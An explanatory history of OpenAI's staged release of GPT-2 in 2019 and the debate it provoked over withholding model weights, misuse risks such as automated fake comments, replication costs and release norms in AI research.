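# From GPT-2's staged release to GPT-3's API-only launch, 2019–2020

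## Model weights and the custom of publishing them before 2019

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that process and write text, from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, releasing the model in stages until November. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service. In both cases OpenAI withheld the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Language researchers had come to expect the weights as part of a publication, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, had made openness part of its public identity.

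### Weights, fine-tuning and access through an API

A model like GPT-2 takes the text so far and computes a probability for every word that might come next. A program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose.

The calculation depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, they hold random values and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The weights are the values the parameters hold after training. At four bytes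 each, GPT-2's weights would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone with that file and a fairly short program can run the model, but someone with only the program would have to find the text, rent the computers and train the model again.

Weights are useful to people other than their maker largely because of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The standard example from the period is BERT, a model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. For each task, they then started from those same weights, added a small output layer, and continued training on labelled examples, such as questions paired with passages that contain the answer. Fine-tuning took much less computation than the initial training. They estimated that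 anyone who started from their trained model could replicate every result in the paper in at most an hour on a single rented Google machine-learning processor, or a few hours on a graphics card.

When a developer publishes a model's weights (now usually called "open weights"), anyone can download, run, and copy the file, and fine-tune it for purposes the developer didn't foresee or would have refused. The developer doesn't learn who these people are. It also can't withdraw the model, because deleting the file from its own website doesn't affect existing copies. If a serious flaw is found later, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. Publication also benefits researchers, who can inspect the parameters directly, work without anyone's permission, and repeat an experiment on a saved file years later.

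When weights are closed, only the developer and those it chooses have the file. The developer may still let outsiders use the model through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the resulting text. Because every request goes through these servers, the provider can log it, charge for it, limit how many a customer makes, block certain uses, and close the account of someone who breaks the rules. The provider can also change or withdraw the model at any time, which helps if the model proves harmful but can disrupt research that is already using it.

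### Release customs by 2018

Machine learning in the late 2010s was an unusually open field. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that its norms "strongly point towards openness", and that researchers put a large share of new work online in papers that shared anything from a rough outline of a design to the source code. They also pointed out that openness comes in degrees. A laboratory may give only a vague description of what it has achieved, publish pseudocode (a program sketched in near-ordinary language), or, at its most open, release source code, a trained model and a tutorial. Outsiders need more skill and computing power to reach the same result when a laboratory shares less.

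Language researchers had come to publish their trained models in full. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, treated four earlier models as GPT-2's "open sourced sister language models". They were ULMFiT from the teaching group fast.ai, ELMo from the Allen Institute for AI, the first GPT from OpenAI, and BERT. Devlin and colleagues gave the web address of BERT's code and trained models in the introduction of their paper. They had built the smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, to the size of OpenAI's GPT to allow a fair comparison of the two designs. On GLUE, a common set of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 against GPT's 72.8.

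The custom soon proved useful. According to *Accenture at CheckThat! 2020* (2020), by 2020 other groups had released many BERT models for other languages and in smaller and larger sizes, any of which could be the starting point for a new task.

BERT is a weaker precedent for GPT-2 than the first GPT, which had the same left-to-right design as GPT-2 and less than a tenth of its parameters. Google's researchers trained BERT mainly to fill gaps. They selected 15 per cent of the words in a passage, hid most of them, and had the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. That suits classifying text and answering questions, but not writing, where there are no words on the right yet. Devlin and colleagues noted that a model needs to see only the left-hand context to generate text. Publishing BERT therefore raised few of the worries that a fluent writing program would.

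Outside language research, developers never released some of the decade's most celebrated systems. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo. It then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself for 40 days. Later it built AlphaZero, which learned chess in nine hours and lost only 6 of 1,000 games to Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, found that DeepMind described its search and training methods in print but did not release source code or weights. As of 2026, the original AlphaZero program was still not public, according to *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

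In late 2017 volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an attempt to rebuild AlphaZero from the papers. Participants ran a program on their own computers that played practice games and sent in the results. After every few tens of thousands of games the project trained a new network, and everybody switched to it if it played better than the old one. Leela beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup for top chess engines in February 2019, and its weights are in the public domain. Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent published similar Go programs, and *Learning to Play* (2026) lists a scaled-down version that began as a student course project. So closed weights held imitators back for a year or so, in a case where the papers explained the method well. Tanksley and Wunsch estimated that publishing the code and weights would have made replication several orders of magnitude cheaper.

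Tanksley and Wunsch thought DeepMind was justified in holding back because the work was commercially valuable. DeepMind did not state this reason itself, but it fits the general pattern. Brundage and colleagues observed that when AI researchers withheld results, it was usually to protect intellectual property, for instance to avoid being beaten to a follow-up result. Companies were also already selling image recognition and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or hostile) through what amounted to APIs. By 2018, then, it was fairly common to keep weights closed when money was at stake. Withholding a research model because outsiders might misuse it was new, and Zhang believed that OpenAI was the first AI laboratory to do it.

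### OpenAI's stated position, 2015–2018

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, *Introducing OpenAI*, it promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and it would share any patents with the world. Staff were encouraged to publish but not required to, and the list did not include trained models.

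Elon Musk, who co-chaired the new organisation with Sam Altman, went further in an interview quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. He argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to put it in as many hands as possible, so that no small group would hold a power that others lacked. OpenAI would later cite the danger of misuse, which on Musk's view was a reason to publish, as a reason to withhold.

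OpenAI's leaders were already discussing limits to openness in private. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, the research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and the technology chief Greg Brockman about a blog essay that a critic had sent to Musk. As Sutskever summarised it, the essay argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that had published everything would have made it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. He didn't dispute this, and wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

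This exchange became public only in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published it in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the organisation of abandoning a mission to create open-source technology (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI picked the email because it helped its case, and the main text of its post cuts Sutskever's sentence short. VentureBeat printed the rest, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". This part is less flattering to OpenAI because it suggests that early openness was partly a way to attract scientists.

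Other messages that came out through the litigation suggest that the email was more than one person's passing remark. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker that giving research away was the best course for now, but perhaps not for a potentially dangerous technology. The founders seem to have regarded openness from the start as a policy for the early years, and to have told the public mostly about that period.

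The change left a trace in the mission statements that OpenAI, as an American non-profit, must file with the tax authority each year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the filing for 2016 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI dropped in the filing for 2018. Fortune (2026) found the older wording in the filing for 2017 as well. Non-profits file after the year has ended, so the filings give only a rough date for the removal and no reason for it.

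The first detailed public discussion of alternatives to full openness came in February 2018, in the report by Brundage and colleagues on malicious uses of AI. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier, and three of its 26 authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Among many other threats they described how synthetic text, images and audio could serve to impersonate people online or sway public opinion. They then asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication, as computer-security specialists do when they keep quiet about a flaw until the affected company has repaired it. The report put forward three arrangements for study:

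- A laboratory could assess the risks of a result before publication and decide on that basis how much to release.
- It could share sensitive results only with organisations that meet set standards of security and ethics.
- It could keep the system on central servers and let customers use it under terms and conditions, an arrangement that the authors called "central access licensing".

The last of these is essentially the API access that OpenAI adopted for GPT-3 two years later. Brundage and colleagues noted that a provider could limit the speed of use, which would hamper large-scale abuse, and could take legal action against customers who broke the terms. They also described four drawbacks. Central access shuts out well-meaning researchers along with criminals. A patient customer may be able to reconstruct the model from its answers. The scheme offers protection only while outsiders lack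 the means to build something similar. It also concentrates power in the provider, which some participants in the workshop considered the biggest threat from AI.

The report warned that nobody should use concerns about misuse as an excuse to reduce openness more than necessary, "for instance, when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". As a safeguard, it said that a laboratory that withholds work should state its reasons publicly so that others can judge them. It recommended none of the three arrangements outright, and it expressed doubt that limiting the spread of code could fully succeed, since well-funded attackers can steal it. OpenAI's own summary, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), mentioned risk assessment before publication and selective sharing with trusted organisations, but not central access.

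Two months later OpenAI turned the idea into policy. In the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, it stated that it published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. This gave clear notice of a change before GPT-2, but it was a very loose rule. OpenAI didn't define "traditional publishing", so a reader couldn't tell whether the phrase covered papers, code, weights or all of them. It also didn't specify how serious a concern had to be or who would decide. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", but didn't connect that need to what it would publish. In February 2019 it quoted the sentence on publishing in a post explaining why it was withholding GPT-2's weights. The signatories included Sutskever, as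 well as Amodei, Clark and Brundage, all three of whom had co-written the malicious-use report.

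## February and March 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and researchers dispute the decision

On 14 February 2019, ten months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. Newspapers reported the next day that the program was too dangerous for the public, and within a week many well-known researchers had taken sides, most of them against OpenAI. They argued about GPT-2 itself and about the example OpenAI was setting, often together. These disputes are separate because withholding a fairly harmless model can still set a good or bad example.

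### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was essentially a larger version of the first GPT, trained on more than ten times as much text. Critics and defenders agreed that the method was not new, but the collection of text was. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted varied, readable prose and found a lot of gibberish in existing scrapes of the web. So they collected outside pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. This gave them 45 million links. They removed duplicates, and also Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, which left 8 million pages of training text. They trained four models of different sizes on these pages and named the largest GPT-2.

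OpenAI's researchers tested the models "zero-shot", meaning without any training for the particular test. The most striking result came on LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing, which a person needs about 50 words of context to guess. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct words the probabilities p1 to pN, its perplexity is (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N). For example, a model that gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would score 4. GPT-2 scored 8.63 on LAMBADA, while the best earlier score, from 2016, was 99.8. This means GPT-2 gave the right word a typical probability of about 12 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before.

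| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | Last words guessed correctly | Weights public in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 35.13 | 45.99% | Yes |
| 345 million | 15.60 | 55.48% | No |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 60.12% | No |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 8.63 | 63.24% | No |
| Best earlier results | 99.8 | 59.23% | |
| People | about 1–2 | over 95% | |

Even the smallest model cut the old perplexity record by about two-thirds, although it predicted fewer words correctly than the best earlier system. Results improved with each increase in size, and Radford and colleagues noted that the largest model still had not learned all it could from the training text.

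On other tests the gains were smaller. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent right, against a previous best of 63.7. People score above 92. The test has only 273 questions, so the gain was about 19 questions. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48. This was a modest gain, but GPT-2 had never trained on that set and the previous record-holder had. GPT-2 beat the record on seven of eight language-modelling datasets and did much worse than the record on the eighth.

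GPT-2 was poor at most practical tasks, and Radford and colleagues described its zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able". When it summarised news articles, it barely did better than a program that picks three sentences at random. It answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that looked the answers up managed 30 to 50 per cent. It could translate a little from French, which surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from its training data and had missed only about 10 megabytes of French.

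The worry was about free writing, where GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI reported that it produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In one widely quoted sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news report with a named biologist and invented quotations. Sebastian Ruder wrote in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, a newsletter for language researchers, that such samples looked extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating".

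Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, was more impressed. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he recalled searching the output of his own dialogue model in late 2016 for a single sentence that made sense in context. He also addressed the suspicion that GPT-2 was stitching together memorised passages. Radford and colleagues had measured how much of the model's writing also appeared in its training text and found less overlap than in ordinary web pages it had never seen.

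### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI published the paper, the weights of the smallest model, and the code for generating text with it. It also posted several hundred unselected samples from the full model. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the dataset and the training code.

The smallest GPT-2 model was the same size as the first GPT, whose weights were already public. OpenAI withheld the next size up, which was as large as the bigger version of BERT that Google had published a few months earlier. BERT was poorly suited to generating text, so it was less open to abuse. Still, OpenAI had set the lowest size limit it could without releasing a smaller model than it had in 2018.

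In its post, OpenAI listed four kinds of misuse that it could foresee:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money)

OpenAI also listed benefits, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. It was concerned about the scale of the four misuses, since people can already do all of them by hand. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, and claimed only that withholding the weights would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, and asked governments to consider monitoring the spread of AI and its effects on society more systematically.

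### "Too dangerous to release"

Most of the public heard a simpler account of the decision. The Independent's headline, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), attributed that judgement to OpenAI itself. Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told readers in a headline to brace for the robot apocalypse.

OpenAI did not use the phrase in its post. It wrote that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called the decision an experiment, and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Cockburn quoted OpenAI's explanation accurately further down the article, but the quoted passages do not go as far as the headline. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI later said it had never meant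 to tell journalists that it knew the model was dangerous. It said it had only been unable to rule that out, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

If a laboratory says a model is too dangerous to release, people can reasonably ask for evidence. OpenAI made the weaker claim that it didn't know whether GPT-2 was too dangerous, which needed less evidence. But headline writers weren't solely to blame for confusing the two claims. OpenAI's post mentioned malicious uses in its opening lines and the company's own doubts only near the end. The Next Web also faulted OpenAI for its email to reporters. Half of it dealt with GPT-2 and half with the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so a hurried reader could easily merge the two topics.

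The announcement also followed months of growing worry about deepfakes, realistic synthetic images and videos of people doing things they never did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*. GPT-2 did something similar with text, so it fitted a story that editors were already running. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous" headline overwrought, but she still thought GPT-2 far surpassed an earlier text-writing program called Stu-Bot, which she compared to a dripping tap beside Niagara Falls. Half a year later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still attributed the decision to how well the model generated fake news.

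### The charge of publicity-seeking

Several researchers thought OpenAI had wanted this coverage. François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, called the affair a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using the danger as clickbait. She told Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), that "we're still very far away from the risks" and that it was too early to withhold any research.

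Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case at greater length that week in a blog post, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, the text of which appears on Zeus News. He thought GPT-2 was good work that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two. In his view, OpenAI had a habit of drawing attention to immature results by stressing human safety. As an example, he cited a New York Times story about OpenAI's finding that a program with the wrong goal learns behaviour its makers won't like, which he thought surprised nobody in the field. He inferred that OpenAI had planned the coverage of GPT-2 because the big stories appeared at the same moment as its own post.

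He was right on that last point. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, and had let some of them use the full model. In a tweet reprinted by The Next Web, the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. A few academics had read drafts, though this did not let them test the model. OpenAI thanked Sam Bowman of New York University, among others, for comments on both the post and the paper. Bowman still became one of the critics.

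Lipton found it plausible that the false articles GPT-2 wrote had alarmed OpenAI's staff. He had taken the risk seriously himself since 2015, when he trained a small network that could forge product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. But he criticized OpenAI for mixing a product-style launch with a thin discussion of dangers. When a reader objected that OpenAI had already explained it was buying time for a debate, Lipton answered that anyone who wants a serious discussion of malicious uses should know that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle".

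Lowe noted that OpenAI was a non-profit and that publicity probably brought in donations, a motive Lipton had left out. He concluded that outsiders couldn't know how much this had influenced the decision, though he knew many of the people involved and believed they cared about the effects of their work. He also thought the questions they raised deserved an answer even if the motive was greed.

The evidence shows that OpenAI sought attention for GPT-2, but not that it withheld the weights to get it. Amodei, Clark and Brundage were writing about synthetic text and restricted publication a year before OpenAI had GPT-2 to promote, and OpenAI had said in its Charter that it expected to publish less. OpenAI could have sincerely believed in restricting publication and also recognized that doing so would attract press coverage. Its motive has no bearing on whether spammers and propagandists would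 have found the model useful.

### Would a public GPT-2 have done much harm?

Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, joked on Twitter that every new human being could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The joke implied that a person could already write anything GPT-2 could. Lowe answered that governments already hire thousands of people to post comments, which works because readers are swayed by how many others seem to share a view. A program that did the writing, he argued, would let those governments post far more, and would let others who can't afford thousands of writers do the same.

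That answer assumes that GPT-2's text passes for human, which Hugh Zhang doubted. In his article for The Gradient, he pointed out that the animals in the unicorn story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that their discovery was both breaking news and two centuries old. He also objected to the choice of topic, because a reader of a story about talking unicorns won't notice a little extra nonsense. According to Cockburn, OpenAI reportedly needed ten attempts to get the story. Zhang concluded that none of the published samples was good enough for someone malicious to use directly. But he had at first linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the raw output was much closer in quality to the chosen stories than he had thought.

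Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He granted that GPT-2 became incoherent over several paragraphs, but worried about short texts, where this weakness wouldn't show. His main example was astroturfing, or faking grass-roots support for a cause. In the American dispute over net neutrality (whether internet providers may favour some traffic), someone had flooded the regulator with comments supporting repeal of the rules. The fraud came to light because nearly all the comments followed the same template. Hiring people to write varied comments would have avoided this, but it costs money and takes time. GPT-2 could write any number of different comments on any headline at almost no cost.

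Zelikman's account of the danger seems better than the press's, which focused on fake news articles. Readers who spent a few minutes on one of GPT-2's articles could often tell something was wrong, but they would only glance at a two-line comment and wouldn't check it for mistakes. Still, Zelikman was reasoning from what the model could write. Neither he nor OpenAI could point to a real campaign that had used such a program, or to a test of whether its output changed readers' minds.

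Zhang's second argument would hold even for a much better model. He divided risky technologies into destructive ones, such as viruses and bombs, and deceptive ones, such as photo-editing software. Society has to restrict the materials for nuclear weapons because knowing about the weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Public awareness does help against deception, which works much less well on people who expect it. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies erased from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Many expected chaos when Photoshop first appeared, but by 2019 it had done little damage, and Zhang thought this was because everyone had heard of it. He concluded that the best defence against machine-written text was to make it as familiar as possible.

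Zelikman disagreed with the comparison, arguing that people online mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they would have little left to rely on if they stopped trusting words. He saw a drawback in each way a wary public might adapt. Websites could make all users prove their identity, but that would end anonymity, and only about 0.1 per cent of Twitter accounts had been verified at the time. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would strengthen existing echo chambers. Or they could write at greater length than a program can manage, but hardly anyone wants to write a comment as long as an essay, and programs would eventually manage that length too.

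Zhang's remedy works best when a lie depends on a single item. Someone who knows about Photoshop can doubt one photograph and still trust the rest. Fake consensus deceives through the number of voices. Readers who learn to doubt comments in general gain some protection from propaganda, but they will also discount real comments from people with something true to say.

Millions of people had already learned from the announcement that machines could write passable prose, and OpenAI had itself written that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online. Zhang argued that an announcement was not enough, because few people read research blogs, while things built from open models reach everyone. His example was a website that showed a new computer-generated face at every visit. He may have a point, but people could build similar demonstrations from the smaller model OpenAI had released,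 and the headlines had reached far more people than most research does.

### What replication would cost, and whom the price shut out

How much harm OpenAI could prevent by withholding GPT-2 depended on how hard it would be for others to build an equivalent model. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai and co-creator of the earlier language model ULMFiT, estimated the computing needed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from the first GPT, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. If training methods had improved enough to offset a longer course of training, it would need about ten times the computing, or 80 GPUs for a month.

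Amazon rented out spare servers with eight GPUs each for $7.34 an hour. At that rate, ten servers cost about $53,000 for 30 days, which Howard rounded to $50,000. He allowed for trial and error to double the bill to about $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight graphics cards for $4,000 to $10,000 and a machine to hold them for about $10,000, which lowered the total to about $20,000.

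Howard's figure is a careful guess but may well be low, because he scaled the cost only by the number of parameters, and OpenAI had also used more than ten times as much text. If GPT-2 went through its text as many times as the first GPT had, training it would take a hundred times as much computing and cost about half a million dollars in rental, though fewer passes would lower the cost. OpenAI had released only the code for producing text, although Howard wrote that it had made its code available, so anyone copying GPT-2 would have to write the training program and rebuild the dataset from the description in the paper. Some people would pay very little for computing, because Amazon gave some start-ups up to $100,000 of it free and Google lent its own processors to research groups that qualified.

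A government, a large company or a well-funded political campaign could easily have paid several times Howard's figure. Howard expected the most serious abuse to come from a foreign state that wanted to expand the disinformation it was already producing, and $100,000 would not deter one. That price would, however, shut out students, small charities, most journalists and many university groups, some of whom might have worked on ways to detect generated text. Anandkumar made the same complaint in a panel discussion that VentureBeat covered, saying that the decision hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to hold back malicious people, who could work from the published paper. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and supported the decision, wrote that he was sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built things with GPT-2 and now couldn't.

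The cost of training a copy of GPT-2 shut out some of the people OpenAI was worried about. Two of its four misuses, impersonation and phishing, are committed by petty criminals as often as by governments, and few petty criminals will spend $50,000 and a month of skilled labour on a program that writes sensible text half the time. Withholding the weights was a real obstacle for them, but only until somebody else trained a copy and released it. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and Zelikman thought one would probably be online within a few. One person who trained a model of the same size that year explained in *Addendum* why he would keep it to himself, but OpenAI could not count on everyone doing so.

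Researchers therefore disagreed about whether delaying the release by a few months did any good. Axios quoted Bowman calling the arrangement a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed down research without making anyone safer in the long run. Howard thought the delay was worthwhile. He compared a sudden release to a zero-day attack in computer security, in which someone exploits a flaw before those at risk know about it, and he didn't want AI researchers to come to accept such surprises. But he also believed that people exposed to machine-written propaganda would need the same tools to recognise and answer it. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

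His uncertainty was reasonable, because a delay is useful only if somebody prepares during it. In February OpenAI had shown that there was something to prepare for, but it had so far given the people who might prepare only the smallest model to work with.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation on risk assessment and access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, took up this gap later in February. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the weights, but objected to how OpenAI had done so. OpenAI had published only a list of bullet points about the dangers. The EFF wanted a proper risk assessment and pointed out that outsiders couldn't do one themselves without the model. The only outsiders it knew to have had access were journalists.

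This criticism is hard to answer, because OpenAI reported many measurements of how well GPT-2 predicted words and none of how well it deceived people. It didn't say how often readers mistook the model's text for a person's, how much money a propagandist would save, or whether a program could detect the fakes. The EFF was asking OpenAI to let academics study such questions. OpenAI could fairly have replied that these studies take months and a release can't be undone, so it made sense to withhold the weights in the meantime, but that is also a reason to start the studies. In May, OpenAI adopted a version of the EFF's proposal when it began sharing the larger models with selected partners.

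The EFF also criticised OpenAI for calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security practice of publishing a flaw only after the program's maker has repaired it. The EFF objected that the public's trust in written text has no maker who could repair it, and that OpenAI had given no date for publication. It argued that waiting would make matters worse, because powerful organisations would copy the model while everyone else remained ignorant of it.

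Howard had used a similar comparison in OpenAI's favour, and each of them was partly right. GPT-2 had no flaw to repair, so it would never become safe to publish. But social networks and email providers could use a warning to improve their filters, much as companies do when they hear of a flaw that has no repair yet. The comparison supports a delay with a purpose and an end, but OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again after six months.

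Others proposed compromises between full release and none. Zhang, who wanted the weights public, suggested that OpenAI should commit to a release date in the near future if it really thought GPT-2 was dangerous. Zelikman, who wanted them withheld, proposed giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contracts for specific research. VentureBeat reported in the same week that researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM had recently drawn up licences that let anyone have a model but forbade certain uses. Such a licence would deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop an anonymous propagandist. By the end of February, the two sides were closer than the tone on Twitter suggested. Most people who wrote at length favoured some access for researchers, but they disagreed about whether everyone else should have to wait, and for how long.

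### The argument over precedent

From the start, OpenAI's argument for withholding GPT-2 was partly about future models. It wrote that the AI field would eventually have to decide what to publish, as biotechnology and computer security had done, and that it hoped its decision would serve as a case study. If that was the purpose, it mattered much less that GPT-2 made errors in its story about unicorns or that a rich government could copy the model.

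Zelikman based his defence on this. He described GPT-2 as "a good toy example, with real implications", on which researchers could practise their judgement before facing a case in which a mistake would do serious harm. He would have preferred a delay of fixed length if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would use it to settle the matter, but he thought a plain refusal to publish would attract more attention. He didn't expect the field to regulate itself, since some organisation will eventually do anything that is legal and profitable, and he hoped the episode would lead to laws.

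Lowe agreed that the field needed practice. He noted that DeepMind had released WaveNet, a program that produced very realistic speech, without initially saying anything about its ethical implications. Some companies had teams that reviewed research before publication, but nobody outside knew what standards they used. OpenAI was the only industrial laboratory he could see doing this in public. The sarcasm of famous researchers disappointed him, because students would learn from it that such questions were beneath them. He suggested a workshop at one of the big conferences and a safety checklist for authors to go through before releasing their work.

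Zhang and the EFF feared that OpenAI's decision would encourage other laboratories to withhold their work. Zhang argued that the field had advanced so fast because people could build on each other's programs within days, and that OpenAI was admired enough for others to follow its example. He also worried that, while everyone would believe OpenAI's results because of its record, a less scrupulous laboratory could announce an impressive model, declare it too risky to release, and leave nobody able to check. The EFF argued that companies already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and published largely because researchers expected everyone to. If a respected non-profit declared withholding acceptable, companies could feel justified in doing the same, and research might come to resemble an arms race between a few large firms. Brundage and his co-authors had given much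 the same warning in 2018.

The critics had the stronger case on GPT-2 itself. The model was erratic, OpenAI had shown no evidence of likely harm beyond the samples, and withholding it would give only a few months' protection and would not hinder the richest offenders. Waiting also had few drawbacks, so the decision is easy to defend as a precaution, though not as a way of preventing much harm. The argument about precedent is more evenly balanced, and both sides can cite the model's weakness. For Zelikman, it made GPT-2 a low-stakes case to practise on. But withholding such a limited model also sets a threshold that almost every later model will meet.

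OpenAI's post did not state its standard for withholding a model. Two of its policy researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, came closest to stating one a few days later, on a panel with Anandkumar and other critics (TWIML, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, 2019). They said OpenAI was being cautious because it wasn't highly confident that people would use the model for good more than for ill. Zhang and the EFF started from the opposite presumption, that researchers should publish unless someone can show a serious danger. The two rules led to different decisions about GPT-2 mainly because nobody had much evidence either way. OpenAI's rule would be even harder to satisfy for a stronger model, because the possible harms grow with the model's abilities and a developer can seldom be confident about how people will use a model they haven't yet had access to.

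## May to November 2019: the staged release and what it found

In February neither OpenAI nor its critics had much evidence of what people might do with GPT-2. In May OpenAI announced two ways to gather evidence. Under staged release, it would publish the four GPT-2 models one at a time, from smallest to largest, and study the effects in between. Under partnership-based sharing, it would give selected research groups access to the unpublished models. By 5 November all four models were public, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described what OpenAI and its partners had learned. Nine of the paper's fifteen authors worked at OpenAI and five belonged to partner teams, so the paper is largely OpenAI's account of its own experiment.

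### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Count in early documents | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement |
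| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Early documents give different sizes because OpenAI had miscounted the models' parameters. In its online code repository, *gpt-2*, OpenAI explains that the original counts "were wrong due to an error", so readers may have seen the small model called 117M and the medium one 345M. The figure for the third model rose from 762 to 774 million, and the exact count for the largest from 1,542 to 1,558 million, though the models themselves did not change.

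OpenAI did not mention a series of releases in its February announcement. It promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a change of position made in May. But in November OpenAI called it "our original staged release plan". When the plan was made matters because a laboratory that plans its releases in advance can decide what to measure after each one and what result would stop the next. OpenAI set no such rule in its May and August posts.

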